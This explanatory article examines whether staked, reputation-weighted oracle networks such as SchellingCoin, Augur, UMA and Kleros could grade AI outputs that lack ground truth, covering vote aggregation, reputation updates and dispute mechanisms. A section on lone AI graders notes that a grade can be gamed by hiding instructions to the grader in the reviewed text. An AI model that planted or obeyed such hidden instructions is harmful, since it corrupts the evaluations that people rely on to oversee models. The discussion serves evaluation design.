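# Staked, reputation-weighted reporter networks for grading AI outputs that have no answer key

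## The problem of grading without an answer key, and the oracle design proposed for it

A staked, reputation-weighted reporter network combines answers from many independent participants into one, without relying on any single participant to be trustworthy. Each participant deposits money, submits an answer, and loses part of the deposit if the network's final answer is different. Answers from participants with good records count for more. Blockchain developers have worked on such networks since about 2014 to supply their programs with outside facts such as prices, temperatures and election results. Researchers have since proposed using the same design to grade the output of AI models when there is no answer key.

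Ground truth is the correct answer or grade, established independently of what any grader says. An answer key supplies it for a multiple-choice test, and automatic tests can supply it for code by showing whether the code runs. But people also ask AI models for forecasts, research reports, summaries and advice, which often lack ground truth. It can be missing for four different reasons.

### Four kinds of missing ground truth

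A forecast lacks ground truth only for a time. If a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut rates in March, the outcome will be known by the end of March. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) separates the decision time, when the outcome is unavailable, from a later resolution time, which may reveal the outcome, a stand-in for it, or nothing usable. To avoid waiting, researchers usually test models on questions that have already resolved, as *Hindcast* (2026) describes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with this approach called temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model, so the model may recall the outcome instead of predicting it.

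The truth about a long proof or a research report already exists, but establishing it takes a lot of work, because someone has to read every step or open every cited source. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on an AI research agent, reports that checking each argument and data point in a long report by hand was extremely laborious and often unreliable. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark whose 9,430 grading criteria took more than 400 hours of expert review. Easier checks exist, but they test something narrower. For instance, a program can test whether a cited page supports a sentence, but that doesn't establish whether the page itself is right. Persuasiveness is also a poor guide. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors that current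 models make.

Other grades rest on shared human judgement. Is this summary fair? No measurement settles that, yet competent readers often agree, and their agreement is the nearest thing to a correct grade. The line between this case and plain fact can run through a single document. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes that AI systems had written after clinic visits, and put suspected errors before a checking panel. The panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses or measurements, which a reader can settle by looking at a number, and only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, which require a view about what belonged in the note. (The suspected errors had already passed a filter for importance, so some of that gap may have arisen before the panel saw them.)

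Finally, some grades are contested in principle. Two informed people may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an answer on abortion or export controls is good. A network can report which view carries the most weight among its participants, but there is no independent correct grade to check that view against.

Benchmark designers sometimes say a task has "no ground truth" when it has many valid answers. *AJ-Bench* (2026) uses the label this way for requests such as listing any three items that meet a condition. Such tasks don't pose the grading problem discussed here, because a grader can check each item. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the distinction formally: a verifier can handle several acceptable outputs, and fails only when the input does not determine which outputs are acceptable.

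### AI graders and the single point of failure

Most people who need grades at scale now use an AI grader, also known as an LLM judge, which is an AI model that evaluates another model's output. The grader receives the original request, one or more responses and a set of criteria, but often no reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample instructions for the usual formats. In pointwise scoring, the grader marks a single response, say from 1 to 10, and in pairwise comparison it picks the better of two. Developers use these grades to rank models on public leaderboards, according to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), and to test products before release.

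The appeal of AI grading is mostly its low price. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, it cost about 27 cents a report once the criteria existed. To check the AI graders, ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled 3,695 pairs of report and criterion. This took about 300 expert judgements per report and covered only twelve reports.

AI graders were less reliable at judging quality in two studies. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, had GPT-5.4 and human raters score the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. On whether answers stuck to the supplied documents, the AI grader's average nearly matched the humans' (1.667 against 1.632). On correctness, the AI grader's average was higher (1.442 against 1.240), and its agreement with the humans on individual answers was barely better than chance, with a kappa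 of 0.144 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found something similar when GPT-4o, by now an old model, marked answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam. The model gave every script a higher mark than the official committee had, and it hardly distinguished strong scripts from weak ones.

Some evidence also suggests that AI graders respond to things other than the answer. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had seven models score the same responses twice, once blind and once with the model that wrote them identified. On political questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored one rival model's answers 1.56 points higher when that model was identified. But the evidence is weak, because only three of the 36 pairings of grader and author in the two main sets of results are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two.

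Relying on a single grader is risky even if that grader is fairly good. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes any lone auditor, human or AI, as a "single point of failure". Any bias it has affects every grade, and anyone who wants a better grade needs to fool only that grader, for example by hiding instructions to it in the text under review. The person or firm running the grader can also change a grade or quietly substitute a cheaper model. Pardasani and Singh point out that whoever runs a grader can claim to have run a test blind, and outsiders cannot verify this.

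### The oracle problem and its usual answer

Blockchain developers met the same difficulty. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies, and a smart contract is a program stored on it that moves money automatically when some condition holds. The computers must all get the same result from the same program, so the program can use only data already on the ledger. *Oracles*, a page of the Ethereum project's documentation, gives the example of one computer looking up a price and getting 3 while another gets 7, which would leave them unable to agree on who owns what. A program that depends on outside facts therefore needs an oracle, a service that supplies them to the blockchain.

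The oracle problem is that a contract is only as reliable as the oracle that supplies its data. In *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023) imagine two developers whose contract pays one of them if the temperature in a city falls below 10°C. That developer bribes the oracle to report a lower figure, and the contract pays. Nobody can correct the figure once it is on the ledger. The bulletin cites an estimate that attackers took $403.2 million in 41 oracle manipulations in 2022.

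The usual remedy begins by replacing the single source with many reporters, participants in an oracle network who each submit an answer to a question. The network computes a single answer from their reports, called the consensus, which may or may not be true. Adding reporters does little by itself, since reporters who lose nothing by lying can all take bribes. So each reporter puts up a deposit, called a stake, and the network takes part or all of it if the report turns out to deviate, a penalty called slashing.

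The network has no ground truth, so it measures a report's deviation from the other reports. The argument that this can work goes back to *SchellingCoin*, a post by the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin (2014). It describes two prisoners in separate rooms who each see the same eight numbers and go free only if they pick the same one. Seven of the numbers look arbitrary and one is 100,000. Most people choose 100,000 because they expect the other prisoner to choose it. An answer that people pick when they must match others without talking to them is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Buterin claimed that for a factual question the truth is "arguably the most powerful Schelling point", so paying people to match each other amounts to paying them to tell the truth. In his design, reporters would submit sealed answers and then reveal them, and those whose answers fell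 in the middle half would earn a reward.

Nobody launched SchellingCoin, but later networks adopted the idea. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) more cautiously describes a "hope" that the truth will act as the Schelling point.

Developers then added reputation weights and dispute rounds. A reputation weight multiplies a reporter's vote according to the reporter's past record. *Towards Trustworthy DeFi Oracles*, a survey by Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2022), describes how the oracle network Witnet raises or lowers a reporter's score according to performance. In a dispute round, someone who thinks an answer is wrong pays a bond to challenge it, and the network decides the question again. Some networks, known as optimistic oracles, skip the vote unless someone challenges the answer.

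Buterin already suggested that the same scheme could establish not only prices but also the result of a computation that nobody can check efficiently. Grading AI output is a natural extension of that idea. Huang and colleagues have worked out a version in some detail, in which people, AI models and ordinary programs report on the steps of a model's reasoning.

### One literature review, from submission to payment

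Suppose a hospital asks a model to review the published evidence on whether a certain supplement prevents fractures. The model returns thirty pages with eighty references, and the hospital wants to know whether the review is "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The review leaves out a large trial that contradicts its conclusion, so a specialist with a week to check it would grade it not acceptable, but the hospital has no such specialist. The ground truth here is mostly of the costly kind, though deciding how much an omission matters takes some judgement.

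The hospital submits the review to the network with a fee of 70 tokens and written criteria: the cited studies must exist, they must say what the review attributes to them, and no omitted study may overturn the conclusion. The network draws seven reporters at random. Each reporter is an operator with an AI grader and has staked 100 tokens. The stake belongs to the operator, so only the operator can lose it. Drawing a small sample of reporters for each job is standard. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) also does this, though its evaluators return scores from 0 to 10.

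Each operator runs its grader on the review. To keep operators from copying each other, each one first publishes a hash of its grade combined with a secret random number. The hash commits the operator to the grade without disclosing it. When all seven hashes are in, the operators reveal their grades, and the network checks each one against its hash.

Five reporters report "acceptable" and two report "not acceptable". Reporters with an ordinary record have weight 1, those with a good record 1.5, and those with a poor record 0.5. If the five have a total weight of 5 and the two have a total of 2.5, the consensus is "acceptable", with two thirds of the weight.

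If nobody challenges the result during the dispute window, the two lose 20 tokens each, and the five share the fee and the lost tokens. But suppose a researcher posts a bond of 50 tokens and points to the missing trial. The network draws fifteen new reporters, who vote twelve to three for "not acceptable". That becomes the final answer, and the payments reverse.

| Participant | No challenge: "acceptable" stands | Challenge succeeds: "not acceptable" |
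|---|---|---|
| Each of the five who reported "acceptable" | +22 | −20 |
| Each of the two who reported "not acceptable" | −20 | +35 |
| The challenger | not involved | bond back, +40 |
| Each of the twelve in the second majority | not involved | +10 |
| Each of the three in the second minority | not involved | −20 |

The network then raises the reputation of everyone who matched the final answer and lowers that of everyone who did not. If the second panel had upheld "acceptable", the challenger would have lost the bond.

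The review is equally bad in both columns, and the seven original reports are the same. The payments changed because somebody happened to know about the trial and thought it worth 50 tokens to say so. The network never consulted the ground truth, because it had none. Some designs rely even more on the dispute stage. *Evidence Markets* (2026) uses a single AI grader to rule on each case and lets others stake money to contest the ruling, but acknowledges that the grader remains a central point of failure.

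### Two questions

Whether such a network can produce reliable grades depends on two things, which are easy to run together.

The incentives need to make reports both honest and careful. An honest operator submits the grade its grader produced, and a careful one pays for a capable grader and lets it open the references. Honesty and care both cost money that a lazy operator saves. The Ethereum project's page on oracles says that staking cannot prevent reporters from copying others or following the majority without checking anything.

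Honest reports can still combine into a wrong grade. In the example, all five operators who reported "acceptable" may have been scrupulous, but their graders may have missed the same trial, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a blockchain network for running AI benchmarks. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, their paper, splits the error of a combined score into random variation and bias. Repeating an evaluation reduces the variation but does not by itself remove the bias.

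Duley and colleagues draw a related distinction between trust in people's intentions and trust in their competence. When reporters submit a city's temperature, competence is hardly an issue because anyone can read a thermometer, so the network mainly has to keep them honest. With a literature review, an operator who has staked 100 tokens may want very much to submit the right grade but have no grader that can determine it.

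## Combining staked reports and tracking reputation

A network can make a weak grader's vote count for less, though it can't give an operator a better grader. To do that, it needs a rule for combining votes and a record of each reporter's past performance. A round uses both, and in most designs it runs much like the hospital's, from selecting reporters to updating their reputations.

### Selection and sealed votes

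Astraea, an oracle design from the University of Toronto, doesn't let most participants choose which question they vote on, to make it harder for an operator to target a question and push for a particular result. Nelaturu, Adler and colleagues describe a successor in *On Public Crowdsource-based Mechanisms for a Decentralized Blockchain Oracle*. The program assigns a reporter a random question only after the reporter has deposited a stake. The stake is capped so that no single vote can settle a question. A second group, called certifiers, may choose their questions but must meet a large minimum stake, which should discourage them from voting unless they feel sure.

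Fair random selection is difficult on a blockchain because every computer has to get the same result. In *DeepThought*, Di Gennaro, Italiano and colleagues (2022) derive their prototype's random numbers from the current block's timestamp and the identity of the computer that produced the block. They acknowledge that someone could, with difficulty, predict these values.

Each selected reporter then commits to a vote by publishing a hash, as in the hospital example. In SchellingCoin, Buterin had reporters hash their account address together with the price, so nobody could pass off another reporter's hash as their own.

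The secret random number in the hash, known as a salt, matters most for yes/no votes, because without it anyone could hash both possible votes and see which one matched. *Advanced Contract Programming Example* (Buterin, 2014) added a salt to SchellingCoin three months after the original post, and DeepThought also uses one.

Sealed voting stops reporters from copying each other and from changing their votes after others have revealed theirs. Private communication is harder to stop, because a reporter can tell a friend the vote and prove it by handing over the salt. Buterin considered discouraging this by letting anyone who learned a reporter's price take that reporter's deposit. He left the idea out, partly because a reporter could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove that the price lay within a narrow range. Sealed voting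 also doesn't make an operator run its grader before voting.

Some reporters will commit and then never reveal. Under Buterin's contract, they lose 0.1% of their deposit. He thought a harsher penalty might scare off large honest deposits, which make the network more expensive to attack. In his numerical example, a vote far from the median loses only 0.003% of the deposit, so not revealing costs more. In the hospital's network, a losing vote costs 20 tokens, so not revealing must cost at least 20 as well. Otherwise, operators who can see from the early reveals that they are losing will not reveal.

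### Turning many votes into one answer

The simplest rule is a majority vote with one vote per reporter, which suits a verdict such as "acceptable". For numerical scores, most networks use the median, the middle value after sorting, because one extreme report can't move it far. If five graders score an output 7, 7, 8, 8 and 0, the mean is 6 and the median is 7. Chainlink, an oracle network that supplies prices to many blockchain programs, publishes the median of its nodes' reports. When yes/no votes are written as 1 and 0, the median and the majority are the same, and anyone who controls more than half the votes controls the result.

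One vote per reporter also invites people to open more accounts. This is called a Sybil attack, and weighting votes by stake is the usual defence, since splitting 100 tokens between ten accounts leaves the total weight unchanged. Buterin's second post does this with a median weighted by deposit. In his test data, six reporters reveal prices:

| Price reported | Deposit | Running total | Payment |
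|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 200 | 200 | penalty |
| 126 | 900 | 1,100 | reward |
| 127 | 500 | 1,600 | reward |
| 128 | 300 | 1,900 | reward |
| 133 | 300 | 2,200 | penalty |
| 135 | 150 | 2,350 | penalty |

Half of the total is 1,175. The running total passes that figure at 127, so 127 becomes the consensus. The contract rewards the reporters whose deposits fall at least partly in the middle half of the running total, between 587.5 and 1,762.5, and charges the others. At the rates in Buterin's example, a deposit of 1,000,000 units earns 90 for a report in the middle half and loses 30 otherwise.

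This payment rule suits prices, where honest reports cluster without matching exactly, but it works badly for verdicts. Suppose reporters with 30% of the weight vote "not acceptable" and those with the other 70% vote "acceptable". After sorting, the minority fills the first 30% of the list, so the last of them fall in the middle half and get paid. Reporters in the top quarter pay a penalty even though they voted with the majority. Networks that ask yes/no questions therefore pay reporters whose answers match the outcome.

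Nelaturu and colleagues' program adds up the stake behind "true" and the stake behind "false", and the larger sum wins. Reporters on the winning side share the fee in proportion to their stakes, and those on the losing side forfeit everything they staked on that vote. The program counts the certifiers' votes separately. If these contradict the reporters' votes, the answer is "unknown", the reporters get their stakes back, and the certifiers lose theirs. The rationale is that the certifiers, not the reporters, chose the question.

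The design also discourages operators from lazily voting "acceptable" every time, which can work well in grading when most submitted work is acceptable. The program pays certifiers from two pools, one for "true" outcomes and one for "false", and each payment takes a fixed share of its pool. If the "true" pool holds 1,000 tokens and the share is one tenth, the first "true" outcome pays 100 tokens and the next pays 90. Certifiers who always say "true" shrink their own rewards, and finding something false becomes relatively more profitable.

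### Weighting by reputation

Stake shows how much money an operator has, which may have little to do with how well its grader works. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) divides existing oracles into those that settle answers by staked votes and those that rely on reputation. Many later designs use both.

The simplest way to combine stake and reputation is to multiply them. Suppose three operators grade the hospital's literature review. One has a stake of 100 and a reputation of 0.5, and votes "acceptable". The other two each have a stake of 50 and a reputation of 0.9, and vote "not acceptable". The vote would be tied at 100 each if only stake counted. Multiplying by reputation gives the large operator a weight of 50 and each small operator a weight of 45, so "not acceptable" wins by 90 to 50.

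In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), reviewers check AI agents' add-on packages for malicious content. The reviewers post stakes, but only reputation affects how much their votes count, so that wealth can't dominate the vote.

DeepThought reduces the influence of stake without removing it. The weight of a vote with stake s and reputation r is

f(s, r) = [α√s + (1 − α)s] · √r

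where α is a setting between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the weight rises in proportion to the stake, and at α = 1 it rises only with the square root, so a reporter needs four times the stake to double its weight. Reputation runs from 1 for a new account up to a fixed maximum. A reporter with a reputation of 100 has ten times the weight of a newcomer with the same stake.

The square root brings the Sybil problem back. At α = 1, one new account with a stake of 100 has a weight of 10, but four new accounts with 25 each have a combined weight of 20. DeepThought counters this through the rewards, which grow faster than the stake:

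g(s, r) = [βs² + (1 − β)s] · √r

At β = 1, winning would earn the single account 10,000 units and the four small accounts 2,500 in total, before any limit set by the money available. Splitting a stake therefore increases influence but reduces income. That should deter an operator who votes to earn rewards, but it is less of a deterrent to someone who would benefit from the grade itself, such as the developer of the model under review.

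### Allora's limit on large stakes

Allora, a network that pays AI models for predictions, ran into a different problem with stake weighting. Its reporters, called reputers, measure how far each prediction was from the outcome. According to Allora's *Reputers*, the network averages these measurements, weighted by stake, and pays each reporter more the closer its measurement is to the average. A reporter with a large stake pulls the average towards its own measurement, so it tends to be closer to the average and earn more. It adds those earnings to its stake, which gives it more influence over the next average. Allora's *Consensus and Rewards* calls this "runaway centralization".

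The remedy is to replace each stake with an adjusted one:

adjusted stake = min(N · a · S / Σ(a · S), 1)

Here N is the number of reporters, S is a reporter's stake and a is the reporter's "listening coefficient", a multiplier that the network tunes to maximize agreement among the reporters. If the coefficients are equal, every reporter with at least the average stake gets a weight of 1, so any stake above the average adds no weight.

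If the reporters have the same stakes of 100, 50 and 50, and the large reporter measures an error of 10 while the two small ones measure 20, the ordinary stake-weighted average is 15. That is equally far from all three reports, even though two of the three reporters agree on 20. The adjusted stakes of 1, 0.75 and 0.75 move the average to 16, which is closer to the small reporters' measurement than to the large reporter's.

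The correction has limits. With stakes of 98, 1 and 1, the large reporter still holds about 94% of the adjusted weight, because the small stakes are tiny relative to the average. A reporter can also get around the correction by splitting its stake. If the reporter with 100 tokens divides them between two accounts, there are four accounts with 50 tokens each, and the reporter regains half the total weight.

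A more basic difference is that Allora's reporters can look up the ground truth, whereas someone grading an AI-written literature review can't look up whether it is acceptable. If the prediction was the price of the cryptocurrency ether in ten days, a reporter waits ten days and looks up the price. Closeness to the other reporters is then a reasonable test of whether the reporter looked up the right number.

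### Truthcoin's vote over a whole ballot

The rules so far settle one question at a time. Truthcoin, which Paul Sztorc designed in 2013 and 2014 to settle bets on future events, takes a ballot of questions together and uses the pattern of answers to judge the reporters. He never launched it, but *From Reality Keys to Oraclize* (2023), a history of early oracles, describes how it would have worked. Reporters hold reputation as tradable tokens called Votecoins, whose total number is fixed. They vote on each ballot and can answer 0.5 to questions that nobody can settle. The network then takes Votecoins from reporters whose answers were far from the result, in proportion to the distance, and gives them to the others.

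Sztorc, in *Truthcoin*, describes the outcome as "a vote weighted by present and past conformity". Past conformity is the number of Votecoins a reporter holds. Present conformity comes from a statistical method, which Peterson and Krug (2015), in *Augur*, wrote out for their own prediction market:

1. The program arranges the reports in a grid, with a row for each reporter and a column for each question.
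2. It computes the average answer to each question, weighted by reputation: ⟨c⟩ = (1/R) · Σ rᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is reporter i's row of answers, rᵢ is that reporter's reputation and R is the total reputation. It then subtracts this average from every row.
3. It computes the weighted covariance between the questions, which shows where the same reporters tend to split in the same way.
4. It finds the principal component, the direction along which the reports differ most, and measures where each reporter lies along it.

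If a bloc of reporters contradicts everyone else on most of a ballot, that split dominates the principal component. The bloc falls at one end of the line and the others at the opposite end, while someone who dissented on a single question stays near the main group. Peterson and Krug changed only the number of components, using as many as it takes to explain a fixed share of the variation, so that penalties stay comparable across ballots. *Witnet* (2017) adopted roughly the same algorithm, with a reputation that reporters earn and lose by doing tasks.

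When reputation can be traded, a reporter's balance doesn't necessarily reflect their past reporting. In Augur's example, a reporter called Jane has 42 reputation tokens, 2 of which were a gift from a friend. Another reporter with 105 tokens has 2.5 times her influence, whether they earned the tokens by reporting or bought them.

In the conference slides *The Oracle Problem*, Sztorc (2017) summarizes the statistical step as "Gleans truth, measures conformity." The algorithm measures conformity directly. It can find the widest split among the reporters, but nothing in the grid shows which side is right. Among AI graders, that split might be between two families of models.

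### Updating the record

Most later designs keep reputation as a score attached to an account. A common update rule is

r(t+1) = (1 − γ) · r(t) + γ · 1[agreed]

where r(t) is the reputation after round t, and 1[agreed] equals 1 if the reporter's vote matched the consensus and 0 if it did not. The setting γ, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the score moves. With γ = 0.1, a reporter at 0.9 rises to 0.91 after a match and falls to 0.81 after a miss. A vote from seven rounds ago counts a little under half as much as the latest one. Over many rounds the score hovers around the share of votes in which the reporter matched the consensus.

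Huang and colleagues use this formula for the human reporters in TRUST, their network for checking AI reasoning. They make reporters with low scores more likely to lose stake when the others outvote them. They write "vote correct" instead of "agreed", but they define an incorrect vote as one that disagrees with the consensus.

DeepThought instead adds one point for a match and subtracts one for a miss. A reporter who matches the consensus 60% of the time gains 0.2 points a round on average, so it reaches a reputation of 100 after about 500 rounds, if the maximum allows it. A reporter who matches 95% of the time gets there sooner, but the two can end up with the same weight. Under the averaging formula, their reputations would settle near 0.6 and 0.95.

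The inputs to a reputation score also affect how reporters behave. *ZONIA* (2024), an oracle for data from connected devices, averages the old score with a new rating based on speed and consistency with other reporters. Rewarding speed makes sense for fetching a sensor reading, but an operator grading a thirty-page literature review would get a better rating by skipping the references to finish sooner.

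A bad record has little effect if the reporter can abandon it. DeepThought starts new accounts at the lowest possible reputation, so nobody gains by starting again, but capable newcomers also begin with hardly any influence. For networks whose operators run AI models on request, *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) considers charging a fee to register an identity. It treats reputation as the probability, given the public record, that an operator is the kind that never cheats. When an audit catches an operator cheating, a suspicious history raises the penalty rate. Without that adjustment, an operator who had already lost most of its stake would have little left to lose. Audits also give the network evidence about an operator that doesn't come from other operators' votes.

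### When agreement can stand in for accuracy

Most of the other designs have no such evidence, and they base reputation on agreement. There is still a good argument for doing so. Suppose three graders judge a long series of reviews as acceptable or not. Two are right 90% of the time and the third 60%, and their errors are independent, so one grader's mistake on a review doesn't make the others more likely to get it wrong.

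A grader disagrees with the majority of the three only if both of the others vote against it. The first grader is right while both others are wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.036, and wrong while both others are right with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054. These add up to 0.09, so the first grader agrees with the majority 91% of the time, and so does the second. The same calculation for the weak grader gives 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33, so it agrees 67% of the time. The resulting reputations of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.67 come close to the true accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 without using an answer key.

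The argument holds only if most of the graders are good. If one grader is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their rates of agreement with the majority are 82%, 76% and 76%. The best grader scores highest, but by so little that the two weak ones still outvote it whenever they agree with each other. The majority is then right 79% of the time, so the network would do better using the best grader's reports alone.

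| Accuracy of the three graders | Agreement with their majority | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 60% | 91%, 91%, 67% | 92% |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 82%, 76%, 76% | 79% |
| 10%, 10%, 40% | 91%, 91%, 67% | 8% |

The agreement rates in the last row are identical to those in the first because swapping every right grade for a wrong one leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. Without ground truth, reputation measures only agreement. To treat it as a measure of accuracy, we need an assumption from outside the network that graders are usually right and err independently. Nelaturu and colleagues explicitly assume independent opinions. Because no oracle can establish a fact by itself, they define a correct answer as the one that a randomly chosen reporter would most likely believe.

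Reporters may also agree because someone bribed them, because each expects the others to give the same false answer, or because their graders share a blind spot. Graders that do well on ordinary literature reviews could be in the last row for a batch of reviews that each omit a crucial trial, and their reputations would not fall.

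## Disputes, appeals and forks

A dispute lets anyone who notices such a mistake reopen the answer. In the hospital example, the researcher posted a bond to get a second vote, which reversed the grade. But the second panel can also be wrong, and a network can't keep voting forever, so each design has to give someone the final decision.

### UMA's challenge window and token vote

UMA is an optimistic oracle best known for settling bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) note in *SoK* that UMA holds votes only after a dispute, while Truthcoin holds them routinely.

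In UMA's documented process, a request comes with written instructions, a reward, a bond and a minimum challenge period. A proposer submits an answer and posts the bond. If nobody objects during the challenge period, the answer becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back plus the reward. Anyone who objects must also post a bond, and a successful objector receives part of the proposer's bond. UMA says 99.8% of requests settle without a vote.

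Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* gives a bond of $750 and a reward of $2. If the network catches every wrong answer, a proposer breaks even with an error rate of 2/752, or about 0.27%, so these terms suit questions whose answers are nearly certain. An operator whose AI grader is wrong one time in ten would need a reward of about $83 to break even on the same bond.

A first dispute on Polymarket can reset the question so that someone can propose a new answer. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. When a dispute goes to a vote, people who have staked UMA tokens have 24 hours to commit secret votes and another 24 to reveal them. An answer wins if 65% of all staked tokens back it. At least 5 million tokens must also take part, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the voting system introduced in 2023.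 A vote that misses either threshold rolls over to the next round, and after four rollovers the system can delete the request. Holders of slightly more than 35% of the staked tokens can therefore prevent any answer from winning.

UMA's penalties are small. At launch, a staker lost 0.1% of the stake for each wrong or missed vote, while the hospital's reporters lose 20% for one bad vote. UMA relies more on the price of its token to deter attackers. Withdrawing a stake takes a week, and UMA expects the token to lose much of its value in that week if voters have just certified something false.

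OpenZeppelin (2022), a blockchain security firm, called the vote the "ultimate source of truth" in UMA's system. The only exception is an emergency procedure that lets a bonded proposal bypass the vote if the system breaks down. Question writers also keep some influence. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from the creators of Polymarket questions, usually issued after the request was made but before anyone had proposed an answer. If reporters were grading an AI's literature review, a late clarification that small trials don't count could decide the grade.

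### Augur's rising bonds and final fork

UMA allows one dispute per proposal, while Augur allows a long series of them at rising prices. Peterson and Krug replaced their earlier statistical ballot with this system. The creator of a question names a reporter, who has 24 hours to answer. Anyone can then dispute the answer by staking Augur's token, REP, on a different one. The bond required is

B = 2A − 3S

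where A is everything staked on the question so far and S is the amount already on the disputer's answer. Suppose the first report is "yes", with a stake of 100, and the two sides keep disputing:

| Step | Bond | Total on "yes" | Total on "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, "yes" | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Dispute in favour of "no" | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Dispute in favour of "yes" | 300 | 400 | 200 |
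| Dispute in favour of "no" | 600 | 400 | 800 |

In Augur, each successful dispute leaves the new answer with twice the stake of the old one. If the last dispute leaves 800 tokens on "no" and 400 on "yes", and nobody disputes the "no", the "yes" side forfeits its 400 tokens. Augur destroys 80 of them and divides the remaining 320 among those who staked on "no", a return of 40%.

Several people can pool their tokens to fill a bond. Once a bond reaches 0.02% of all REP, the next dispute has to wait for a new weekly window, which gives honest holders time to raise the next bond. Each bond after that is roughly double the last, so after about seven more disputes the bond reaches 2.5% of all REP and Augur forks.

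In a fork, Augur's REP token splits into a separate token for each possible outcome. A yes/no question produces three, because "invalid" is also an outcome. Holders have up to 60 days to exchange their old tokens for one of the new ones, and they can't reverse the exchange. The outcome that attracts the most tokens becomes final. Until then, Augur can't settle any other question. Peterson and Krug call forking "the nuclear option" and want the threat of it to lead people to settle most disputes early.

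The threat works only if lying in a fork costs more than it earns. Peterson and Krug expect traders to avoid a version of Augur whose reporters have lied, which would make that version's token worthless. An attacker must move more REP to the false version than honest holders move to the true one, and so sacrifices about half of all REP. The attacker can win at most the money in unsettled bets, including side bets elsewhere that follow Augur's results. If Augur holds $10 million in bets and side bets add another $5 million, half of all REP must be worth more than $15 million. The total value of REP must therefore exceed $30 million, three times the bets on Augur itself. For a safety margin, Augur adjusts its fees to keep the total value of REP near five times those bets.

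All this assumes that only an attacker would choose the false version. Peterson and Krug concede in a footnote that some honest holders might choose it by accident or through carelessness, and that nobody could tell them apart from an attacker's accomplices. The assumption is reasonable for an election result, but many honest holders could read all thirty pages of the hospital's review and still choose "acceptable". Augur might not accept the question anyway, since its reporters can declare a question invalid if its wording is ambiguous or subjective.

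Augur's fork mechanism was tested live in 2026 on a question about NASA's Artemis II moon mission. The Defiant's *REP jumps 50% in a week as dev gets community support* reported the plan beforehand. The foundation that oversees Augur's development supported the experiment but said it would not take part. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated article on Augur's next design, describes the "Moon Fork" as a trial of whether holders will coordinate on the truth when they have a financial incentive not to. Because anyone can find out what happened on a public space mission, the fork tests incentives much more than judgement.

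### Kleros's juries and appeals

Kleros comes closer to grading, because its jurors often judge the quality of someone's work. In *Kleros*, Lesaege, George and Ast (2021) imagine a French entrepreneur who hires a programmer in Guatemala to build a website and is unhappy with the result. Kleros draws three jurors at random from almost 3,000 people who have staked its token, PNK, in a court for website disputes. People who stake more are more likely to be drawn. The jurors have three days to examine the evidence and vote.

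Either side can appeal, and each appeal brings in a larger panel. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* describes exponential growth in the number of jurors and the fees. If each appeal draws twice as many jurors plus one, a panel of three grows to 7, 15, 31 and 63. According to Kleros's advice on setting up courts, a case that is appealed enough times can move to a more general court, and eventually to the General Court.

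Jurors in every round gain or lose according to the final ruling. The first three jurors are therefore trying to match a later panel that doesn't exist yet, so they have less to gain by colluding. Kleros divides each round's fees and lost deposits among the jurors in that round who matched the final ruling, which favours a lone dissenter whose view prevails on appeal. Suppose the hospital's network used this rule, and six of the seven original reporters voted "acceptable". If an appeal reversed the grade, the seventh would collect the whole fee of 70 tokens and six penalties of 20, or 190 tokens in all. Nethermind calls this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

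Kleros overstates the case when it tells users that appeals ensure that the final decision "will always converge to the truth". Larger panels converge on whatever most potential jurors believe, which can be wrong. If each juror is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of fifteen 79%. But on a hard case where each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of fifteen 21%.

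Another weakness of appeals is that later jurors know how the earlier ones voted. *ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, avoids this by having two separate panels vote at the same time. If they agree, the answer is final after 48 hours. If not, a third panel breaks the tie. This keeps the second panel from copying the first, but outsiders can't submit new evidence, so if both panels of graders missed the trial, they would agree and their answer would become final.

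A reply to the proposal raised a problem that affects many staked votes. The program counts the winning side of the final vote as honest, so an attacker who wins collects the penalties from everyone who told the truth. If honest voters had staked 50,000 ether and the penalty were 15%, the attacker would collect 7,500 ether, then worth about $17 million, on top of any winning bets. The proposer agreed that this was "a real problem" and considered sending the penalties to a common treasury.

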